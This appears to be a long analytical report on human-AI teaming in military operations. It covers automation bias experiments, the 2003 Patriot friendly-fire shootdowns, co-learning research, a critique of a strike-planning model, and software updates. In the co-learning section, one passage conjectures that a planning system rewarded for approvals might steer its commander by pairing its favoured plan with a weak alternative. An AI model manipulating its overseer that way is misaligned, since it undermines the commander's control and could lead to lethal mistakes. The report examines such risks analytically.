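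To get the whole gain, however, she must always recognise which kind of case she has. If she recognises each kind correctly 90% of the time, her accuracy falls to 91.7%. At 70% it falls to 88.0%, slightly worse than if she followed the AI every time. She needs to be right about 73% of the time to break even. Wrongly overriding the AI in a familiar case lowers her accuracy by 17 points, and familiar cases are four times as common as unfamiliar ones, so wrong overrides soon cancel the gains from justified ones.

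An officer who is poor at spotting unfamiliar cases would therefore get more answers right by always following the AI. That might still be the wrong policy for weapons, because the calculation gives shooting down a friendly aircraft the same weight as mislabelling a truck.

The example also shows why a general rise in trust is hard to interpret. Operators came to trust their AI tools more during DASH 3, one of the US Air Force's planning trials, but more trust helps only in cases the tools handle well.

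### Testing automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a national security task. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

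Participants began with five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten harder rounds that followed, parts of the aircraft were hidden and participants had only 10 or 7 seconds to answer. After they answered, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and they could switch to it. The researchers varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

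Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated probability of switching on an AI system's advice rose and then fell with participants' background in AI, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Switching after AI advice also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25% of the time among people who got every practice round wrong to 18% among those with perfect scores.

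The main measure counts switches after both good and bad advice, so the curve shows openness to advice more directly than it shows over-reliance. Participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two kinds of advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

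The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half the rounds, so counting only those roughly doubles the rates, to 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as well tested (8.5%) as for those still in testing (4.6%), and about equally often for AI and human advisers. Well-calibrated people should behave this way if a description of testing is all they have to go on.

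Something about the cadets protected them, but the comparison cannot show that it was military training, because the civilians came from nine countries and did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also not yet officers, and they were not under fire.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. They describe counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their total of 516 cadet rounds is almost exactly the 519 expected if they included every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% with advice). If they did, cadets who answered correctly at first and kept their answer when the AI agreed were counted as rejecting correct advice.

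Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that offers stronger evidence of aversion. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system and showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The participants and the interface were much closer to actual operations than those in the aircraft task. Still, an officer who rejects a correct target identification when many civilians are nearby may not be making a mistake, because she may accept that the target is real but think the strike is wrong.

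Experienced people can also rely heavily on bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

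The results from medicine and the military vary too much to give an army a single rate of automation bias to use in planning. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong, many times the rate among the cadets. This may be partly because the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. They also knew they were in a short test, whereas an air defence crew may watch a screen for weeks before anything happens.

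### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of mistaking something friendly for a target was much lower. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

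The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), ground crew had checked the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio challenge with a code, and found it working. It failed at some point afterwards, most likely because it lost power, and no warning appeared in the cockpit.

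The Patriot battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of which aircraft were flying where. It could send the encrypted IFF challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

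The British board of inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

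Blaming this on automation bias in a few soldiers would be unfair, because they had almost no evidence that the display was wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if people trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following their organisation's procedures, whoever wrote the procedures is at fault.

In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone ordered the launchers to ready. This safeguard was meant to give officers a second look at each target.

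On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. According to Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the target. Each report made the others more convincing. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

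Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18.

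In both versions, people took a false track for a missile, but the accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because an officer misunderstood his equipment. He thought of "ready" as a stage before firing, but in automatic mode it amounted to permission to fire. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whereas Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

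The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that in 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so few real missiles, even a tiny error rate can make most alarms false. A system that mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

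The weakness was known before the war. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises in the region, and it recommended running the systems manually. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but he writes that the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War.

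The automation also worked as intended against Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes in nine engagements and a probable success in the ninth. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, and Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Within two weeks, US forces had gone from relying on the automation too much to relying on it too little, though luckily no more missiles came.

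### Remedies for over-reliance

In the Israeli experiments, explanations reduced aversion and led people to consider recommendations more carefully, which is good evidence that explanations help with under-reliance. Their effect on over-reliance is harder to predict. On the night of the Tornado shootdown, an accurate explanation, such as "flight path matches an anti-radiation missile, no IFF response", would probably have made the crew more confident. A message that nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted challenge would have been more useful, because it would have told the crew that the lack of a response proved little. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted people to verify the output themselves, while simplistic or very demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

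A forced delay might have saved the Tornado, if the British board was right about reclassification. Delay helps when new information is likely to arrive in the meantime, but it is dangerous when the threat is real and fast. The crew in Kuwait had good reason to think they were about to be hit. Putting the launchers on standby before the second shootdown was also a kind of delay, but it gave the tactical director no new information about the track and added a step he could misunderstand. The captain at the river could wait a compulsory minute before striking a parked launcher with little risk, unless its crew was about to fire.

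A second judgement is a more general remedy, provided that it is independent. Suppose two operators each mistake one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same aircraft once in 10,000 times. If the same radar interference causes both mistakes, they will be wrong together once in 100 times, and their agreement will make everyone more certain. Something like this happened near Karbala, where two batteries and a command centre confirmed one another's error. A better second judge would use a different kind of sensor, or at least look at the raw data before learning what the machine and the first operator had concluded.

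An easier check is to have subordinates explain their plans back to the commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) count this kind of briefing among the Army's existing means of keeping human control. If the batteries had replied that their launchers would fire automatically once ready, the tactical director might have cancelled the order. A machine could similarly display the consequence of a command before carrying it out.

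Leaving officers to ask for a second opinion only when they feel unsure is less reliable, partly because fatigue distorts their confidence. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. They used its cues fairly sensibly even when tired, but fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. The software was of limited help, since its cues did not improve detection when people were alert.

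The remaining remedy is to plant errors in training, because people learn slowly from failures that are rare. If the software fails in 3% of cases, an instructor doesn't have to wait for a failure but can insert wrong labels into an exercise, let the trainees act on them, and then show them what they missed. Hawley recommends training with "tough cases" of this kind instead of the rote drills that Patriot crews practised before 2003.

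The Army partly followed this advice. It added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Crews had apparently learned to recognise the planted errors better than unfamiliar situations in general. His account is expert testimony and gives no error rates for crews with and without the new training, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

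Which errors instructors plant therefore matters more than how many. In the worked example, unfamiliar cases produce nearly four-fifths of the AI's mistakes, so a similar share of the planted errors should appear in unfamiliar cases. If instructors scatter errors evenly through familiar cases, trainees learn to distrust the machine where it is most reliable. Instructors should also tell trainees how common real failures are, or a week of planted errors could leave them overriding software that is almost always right.

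### When people mostly approve

A remedy that relies on human judgement stops working if that judgement deteriorates. Operators who supervise an automated system get less practice at doing the job themselves, and Hawley reports that this is already a significant problem among pilots who rely too much on automated flight controls. He also argues that automation increases the need for training, because a supervisor has to understand both the task and how the system performs it. An Army general described the supervisor's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A person who must approve many decisions at once has even less time to think about each.

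Brittain-Hale and Soldaat extend the concern about operators to commanders. They draw on the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz, who thought commanders developed *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, through experience and repeated practice. Officers who spend their careers approving an algorithm's plans may never develop it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to make officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, practise arguing against recommendations, and keep a way of working without AI. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure the judgement of officers who have worked with and without such tools.

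A common reply is that people also make serious mistakes when they rely on their own judgement. On 23 March 2003, the day after the Tornado was hit, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications and a changing battle plan among the causes, and says the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. In 2015, US forces bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for a Taliban target, and killed 42 people.

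People have also overruled machines that were right. Kahn and colleagues cite the case of Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, a failure that is hard to blame on the crew or the equipment alone. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the Navy blamed misidentification under pressure, as well as degraded links and identification equipment. According to one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. The crew could not rely on their equipment, and their judgement did not make up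 for its failures.

These cases are a good argument against simply removing the machines, but a weaker answer to the worry about skill loss. An officer who loses her skill still has a machine that fails in unfamiliar cases, and she is less able to notice or correct the failure. In the worked example, the officer raised the team's accuracy from 88.6% to 93.6% by handling the unfamiliar cases herself at 80% accuracy. If lack of practice lowers her accuracy on those cases to 70%, the team's accuracy falls to 91.6%. If hers drops to 55%, she adds nothing, even if she still recognises every unfamiliar case.

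A unit could find out whether this is happening by regularly testing its officers on unfamiliar cases with the AI switched off. Simulators make such tests possible, though Hawley notes that the extreme situations where people most need to intervene are also the hardest to reproduce in training. Army personnel practices are another obstacle, since Patriot operators often change jobs before they become fully proficient.

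## How people and machines adapt to each other

While the captain learns when to rely on her planner, the planner may also be adjusting to her corrections. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) call this co-learning, a process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other over time as they work together. Some co-learning is unplanned, as when she notices that a scout always circles before it reports a vehicle and starts watching for it to circle. An army can also arrange co-learning, for example through exercises that neither the people nor the machines can finish alone.

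### Two learners at once

Suppose a scout aircraft passes 400 metres too close to an enemy radar. The captain orders it to fly 400 metres wider next time, and its software, which has also learned from the near miss, adds another 400 metres. Either correction alone would have worked, but together they put the aircraft 400 metres too far out, where it sees little. The captain and the software then each take 400 metres off, and the aircraft is too close again.

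If the captain corrects a fraction *a* of the error after each flight, and the software corrects a fraction *b*, then:

next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

The error shrinks to zero only if a + b is between 0 and 2. With the software frozen (b = 0), the captain's corrections can be quite imprecise, since any correction smaller than twice the error brings the scout closer to the right distance. If both sides correct the whole error, a + b equals 2 and the scout alternates between too close and too far forever. Correcting half each would remove the error in one flight, but neither side knows how much the other will correct.

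That example has a single right answer, but when several answers would work, the partners also have to settle on the same one. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) note that a robot that treats its partner as fixed may cause the person to change again, so the pair oscillates or drifts. They used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players must make one of three dishes together without speaking, much like a captain and a scout during jamming.

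In the *NestRL* experiments, programs that practised in pairs until they agreed succeeded every time with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Even programs that had settled on the same dish often failed when paired with each other, apparently because each original pair had developed private signals.

The researchers instead trained a set of partners that could adapt, then froze them and trained the final agent with them. That agent learned to commit to a dish early so that its partner could follow. Playing with 25 people, it delivered the dish in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 52.0% for the strongest rival method. A cooking game is very different from a river crossing, but an army could also change one partner at a time.

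The machine's learning speed can also affect the outcome that a person and machine reach. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), people used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a display as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on the hidden action of a machine pursuing its own objective. In a test of seven learning speeds with 20 people, the slowest machine led to a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its action alone. The fastest machine reacted so quickly that the person could in effect lead, which gave the person a better result.

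In another experiment, with 20 different people, the machine tried slightly different ways of responding to the person and kept adjusting in whichever direction improved its own result. The outcome moved towards what was best for the machine and left the people worse off, even though they kept choosing the best action open to them.

A military planning system is supposed to pursue its captain's goals, but training can give it slightly different ones. If developers score the system by how often the captain accepts its proposals, it might learn to pair the plan it rates highest with a weak alternative. The captain could then choose sensibly every time and still be steered towards the system's plan. This is a conjecture based on a game with a bar on a screen, but it is a reason to score planning systems on results instead of approvals.

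There is also an argument against letting the person and the machine both learn. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) studied devices that turn brain activity into movements, such as those of a cursor. Under their assumptions, a device and user that adapt together cannot do better than the best fixed device with a user who learns to control it well. But designers must find that device at the start, and concept drift can soon make it a poor choice. The result is still a reason to prefer occasional, tested updates to continuous change.

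Research on body-machine interfaces, which let a person control a device through body movements, offers a possible compromise. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* suggests that some users might benefit if the machine adapted quickly at first and then more slowly, giving them time to consolidate what they had learned.

### A search-and-rescue experiment

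Few studies observe people and machines adapting to each other. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and found mutual adaptation in only seven. Only eleven of the 50 followed people and machines beyond a single episode.

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested 45 people, some of them from the Netherlands Defence Academy. Each participant played a rescue worker in a simple computer simulation of a village after an earthquake, working with a robot to carry victims to a command post. The human knew that mud slows movement and that a severely wounded victim needs two carriers. The robot lacked this information, but it had the information that two team members must open a jammed door together and that standing in a doorway protects against further earthquakes.

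The researchers divided the participants into two groups. The 22 people in one group had to learn from the robot's behaviour, such as when it moved back and forth in front of a jammed door. The 23 in the other could also exchange explanations and requests with it. If they still didn't understand, a message from headquarters prompted them to think about what the robot was doing. Everyone did two training runs and then a test run containing all four situations.

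| Measure | Behaviour only | With explanations and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| Knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| Knew where to take shelter | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
| Average mental load, from 0 to 20 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Average moves through mud by the human | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Average earthquake hits on the human | 11.1 | 8.5 |

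Explanations and prompts clearly improved understanding but did not reliably improve the team's performance. The difference in earthquake hits was statistically significant, but the difference in mud moves could easily have been due to chance. Both groups rated the collaboration about equally. All the teams finished the mission and rescued the same number of victims, so the researchers could not compare them on the most important outcome.

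The task may have been too easy to reveal a real benefit. Van den Bosch and colleagues also suggest that the extra mental effort might help after longer practice than their short experiment allowed. But an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *A study into Human AI Co-Learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch, 2021), also found that people learned more about the robot but the team did no better. A commander should not assume that a crew that can explain its machine well will also fight better with it.

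The experiment also tested only the human half of co-learning, because the researchers had scripted how the robot would adapt. For example, after the robot had carried one victim jointly with the participant, it switched to a rule for helping with such victims. Its behaviour changed in a few predictable steps, so the two could not end up correcting for each other endlessly, as in the scout example.

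When the robot did something odd, participants made up a reason for it. One saw it walk through mud and concluded that robots were allowed to do so and humans were not. Many in the behaviour-only group thought that a robot sheltering in a doorway was doing nothing. The captain could misread a circling scout in the same way. Unless someone tells her what the circling means, more hours with the aircraft may only make her more confident in the wrong explanation.

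However, explanations do not help everyone. *Do We Learn From Each Other* (Lu, Yan and Huang, 2024) found that AI feedback and the way work is organised could harm learning on both sides in some groups, depending on people's capacity for cognitive reflection (roughly, the habit of questioning a first answer).

Too little opportunity to learn may also explain some of the poor results in the wider literature. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two did better alone. Most of the studies were designed with little attention to human learning.

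### A model of a strike-planning team

Simulation lets researchers explore dynamics that are hard to observe in a short experiment. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) models co-learning with system dynamics, representing it as six quantities whose rates of change depend on one another.

| Quantity | Starting value | Rate of change, as printed |
|---|---|---|
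| Human expertise, H | 0.50 | α₁F_HA − β₁C |
| AI competence, A | 0.40 | α₂F_AH − β₂σ |
| Shared situation awareness, S | 0.25 | γ₁F_sync − γ₂Δ |
| Trust calibration, T | 0.40 | δ₁PG − δ₂EQ |
| AI authority, U | 0.20 | k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ |
| Human cognitive load, C | 0.30 | θ₁TR − θ₂(1 − U) |

The Greek letters with subscripts and the three k's are weights. F_HA is the feedback the human gets from the AI, and F_AH is the feedback the AI gets from the human. F_sync represents updates that align their understanding of the situation, and Δ represents gaps in what either can observe. PG compares the AI's competence with the human's, TR is the rate at which tasks arrive, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. For example, human expertise grows with feedback from the AI and shrinks as mental workload rises.

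Five feedback loops connect these quantities, and two are self-reinforcing. Better explanations speed up learning on both sides, and an AI system that beats expectations gets more authority, which brings it more data and may improve it further. The other three loops have a restraining effect. Rising uncertainty lowers the AI's authority, and greater authority brings more supervision and more demands for explanation. When the human's workload passes a safety threshold, the system cuts the AI's authority and slows the flow of tasks.

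Maathuis and Cools applied the model to a hypothetical cyber attack on an air defence network in a coastal city. The attack would shut down the network's command servers for 60 minutes so that crewed aircraft could get through. A human operator and an AI system spend an hour on the proportionality assessment, which weighs expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage. The uncertainty is high, at 0.35, because the attack might also cut hospital data links and shipping control systems.

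For the first 30 minutes of the simulation, the humans and the AI both learn, the AI's authority rises gradually and the proportionality score stays just above zero. Trust then collapses too fast for the oversight loop to reduce that authority gradually, so the system withdraws it abruptly. Military advantage in the model depends partly on the AI's authority, so it also falls sharply, while expected civilian harm stays high. The score is positive for 44% of the planning window, which fails the model's legal test, so the planners must delay the strike, abandon it or plan it again.

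### Checking the model's equations

Maathuis and Cools assumed the model's parameters and did not test it with human subjects, so the 44% figure is not evidence of how often real planning teams reach lawful decisions. Readers cannot reproduce the result because they give values for only three of the weights and no formula for the proportionality score.

One particularly odd assumption is that the attack's military advantage shrinks when a planning program loses some of its authority. The advantage lies in getting aircraft past the air defences, which is worth just as much when the program has less authority. Some of the fall in the score therefore comes from how the model defines advantage.

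Maathuis and Cools do give all the numbers needed to check the authority equation at the start of the case. The weights are 0.45 for trust, 0.35 for shared awareness and 0.25 for uncertainty:

dU/dt = 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18

The awareness and uncertainty terms are both 0.0875 and cancel out, leaving only the trust term. The result is positive, so the AI's authority rises despite the high uncertainty. But under the policy stated in the case, authority must fall whenever uncertainty spikes.

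With uncertainty at 0.35, authority falls only when 0.45T + 0.35S is below 0.0875. If trust and shared awareness were equal, both would have to be below about 0.11, compared with starting values of 0.40 and 0.25. Authority therefore starts to fall only after both have largely collapsed, which fits the late and abrupt withdrawal in the simulation. Even an uncertainty of 1, presumably the maximum, would not reduce authority at the starting values, because its rate of change would still be positive, at 0.0175. Authority would fall from the start of the case only if the weight on uncertainty were more than 0.76, about three times the value used.

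The equation also sets how fast authority changes, not how much there is. If trust and awareness never improved, authority would still grow by 0.18 per unit of time until it hit a limit. A commander would more naturally tie the level of authority to current conditions, so that it changed only when they did.

The workload equation seems to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the term (1 − U), which is the share of work the human still does by hand. This slows workload growth by 0.8θ₂ when the AI has little authority (U = 0.2), but by only 0.2θ₂ when it has a lot (U = 0.8). More manual work would therefore reduce the operator's workload, although the accompanying text describes autonomy as relieving it. This may be a printing error that is not in the simulation code.

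If the sign is changed so that manual work adds to workload, the safety loop gives the operator more to do when she is already overloaded, because it takes authority from the AI. Slowing the flow of tasks could compensate, but an enemy may not allow that.

The trust equation has a similar problem. Maathuis and Cools do not define EQ, but the case includes a value for "explanation quality". If EQ means that, the equation lowers trust as explanations improve, although the term is supposed to discourage reliance on poorly explained advice. T is also meant to represent calibrated trust, which should sometimes give the AI less authority, but it acts as a level of trust because a higher value always gives the AI more.

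The best argument for writing such models is that these faults are easier to find in equations than in a general statement that autonomy should adapt to trust and uncertainty. Before using one, an army would need to measure its weights in exercises and check how it behaves at the extremes.

### New people, new software and old habits

Armed forces regularly separate people and machines that have adapted to each other. Suppose the captain often asks her planner for a "quick look", and it has learned that she means one pass at high altitude. Her successor uses the same words for a low pass over the road. The scout then flies too high, though neither the officer nor the planner is at fault. The cooking programs that failed with strangers had a more extreme form of this problem.

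Faster adaptation would make handovers less disruptive. *CooT* (2025) describes a program that played the cooking game Overcooked with one simulated partner and was then suddenly switched to another with different preferences. It needed 3.67 games on average to recover, and never more than six. But those partners had simple quirks, such as a dislike of standing still or of picking up dishes, and a bad game had no consequences. In a military unit, a machine is unlikely to get four practice river crossings to adapt to a new captain.

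A unit could store each officer's preferences separately from the planner's lessons about the mission. This would be better than wiping the planner's memory at each handover, which would lose what it had learned about the enemy and the terrain, or keeping everything, which would leave the new captain with her predecessor's preferences. Separate storage would also help when day and night crews share a planner, since otherwise each crew's corrections could undo the other's. Preferences and lessons are easier to separate in written notes than in trained parameters.

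The captain takes her habits to her next post. If circling usually meant in her old unit that a scout aircraft had found something, but in her new unit it means the aircraft has lost its radio link, she may wait for a report that is not coming. She is more likely to make this mistake than a beginner, who has no reason to assume that circling means anything in particular.

A software update can have much the same effect without anyone changing jobs. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) describes a Tesla driver who received a new test version of the company's driving software in September 2023. The car swerved towards the median at high speed, and he had to intervene. Several other drivers reported similar problems, and they did not know what had changed.

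An update can also introduce errors while improving average performance. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 problems each, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those. No single warning sign predicted the flips across all the tasks and updates. These rates may not apply to the much larger models now in use.

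Even an update that introduces very few new errors can make a team worse. In the earlier worked example, the AI was right in 97% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones. The officer reached 93.6% accuracy by following it only in familiar cases. Suppose an update makes the AI right 95% of the time in both.

| | AI alone | Officer with her old habits | Officer who now always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
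| Before the update | 88.6% | 93.6% | – |
| After the update | 95.0% | 92.0% | 95.0% |

The AI has improved by more than six percentage points, but the team gets worse until the officer changes her habits. In familiar cases she still follows the AI, which now makes slightly more mistakes there than before. In unfamiliar cases she still overrules it, although she is right 80% of the time and it is now right 95% of the time. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues for this reason that developers should keep updates compatible with what users expect of the system. If this update had kept the AI at 97% in familiar cases, the team would still have been right 93.6% of the time with the officer's old habits. Its accuracy would not have fallen while she learned to rely on the AI in unfamiliar cases too, and would then have risen to 96.6%.

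People may not notice when a system changes. Mohanty and colleagues had people identify faces in historical photographs using one of two recognition models, without telling them which one or when it changed. They also had ten regular users of a photo identification site compare the models for two weeks and keep diaries. People had trouble noticing the changes and formed conflicting theories about how the models worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other research in which simply announcing an update helped to repair trust after failures.

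The captain cannot learn from the announcement of an update what she should do differently. Moghaddam and Alipour note that researchers who propose adaptive systems rarely specify how anyone should approve, activate or withdraw an update. In their example of a civilian workplace with mobile robots, they recommend running the new version alongside the old one before the new one takes control. An army could run both versions on recordings of past missions and collect the cases in which their outputs differ. Reviewing a few dozen of those cases would prepare the captain better than a notice that average accuracy had gone up. She would need a similar session if the unit went back to the old version after she had got used to the new one.

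## How a machine is given context and intent

In military use, "context" means whatever a machine needs to know about a situation, beyond its sensor data, to act as its commander would want. This includes more than the text a language model reads. A captain who knows how her planning system behaves still has to tell it about each mission. Before a night crossing, for example, cameras and radio receivers can pick up vehicles in the hills, but they can't show why the crossing is planned, that friendly troops are due at 04:30 or that people are asleep in the village.

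### Beyond the sensors

For the river crossing, the planner needs at least this much:

| Context | At the river | Usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the brigade across without rockets hitting the bridge | Written orders, or a scoring function |
| Rules of engagement | No strike near the village without the brigade commander's approval | Constraints in software |
| Friendly plans | Engineers reach the far bank at 04:30 | A shared database of positions and timings |
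| Civilian presence | The village, and anyone on the roads out of it | Map layers, no-strike lists, recent reports |
| Age and source of each record | One scout photographed a launcher 50 minutes ago | Date and source fields in the record |
| Test conditions | Engineers tested the image software in clear weather | Test reports and operating limits |

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. No-strike lists name protected places, such as hospitals and schools.

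Databases and maps suit facts with a place and a time, and constraints suit limits that software can measure, such as distance from a village. But many rules of engagement depend on judgement, such as whether a driver shows hostile intent. A program can apply such a rule only after someone has reduced it to something measurable, which may represent the rule poorly. It is usually safer for the program to pass those cases to a person.

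Test conditions are easy to leave out because they describe the machine and not the battlefield. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are old and newer models may do much better, but an average over all weather conditions would still mislead a captain in fog. If the planner had the test results as data, it could compare them with tonight's forecast and mark the scouts' reports accordingly.

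### Stale records

A record that was accurate when entered can be wrong by the time someone uses it. How quickly this happens depends on what was recorded. If a launcher has a 30% chance of moving in any given hour, the chance that it is still where a scout photographed it *t* hours ago is 0.7^t, or 94% after ten minutes, 49% after two hours and 12% after six.

A building's use can change even though its location doesn't. If 3% of the buildings on a target list changed use each year, about 26% of ten-year-old records would be wrong (1 − 0.97^10). No single expiry date would suit records of both launchers and buildings, so software needs to account for the type of object a record describes as well as the record's age.

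The date field can mislead too, because some databases store the date of the last edit. A clerk who corrects the spelling of a place name can then make a ten-year-old observation look new. The source field matters because two records that seem to confirm each other may both come from one old report. A language model can lose the date or the source when it summarises. "Scout 2 photographed a probable launcher at the quarry at 02:10" easily becomes "there is a launcher at the quarry".

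### From an order to an action

The brigade commander's intent allows strikes only on launchers that threaten the crossing. The planner has to turn this into goals it can measure, so it proposes to find every launcher within 30 kilometres of the bridge by 05:00. This goal uses distance to stand in for threat, so it includes a broken-down launcher 20 kilometres away and leaves out a working one 32 kilometres away that is driving towards the river.

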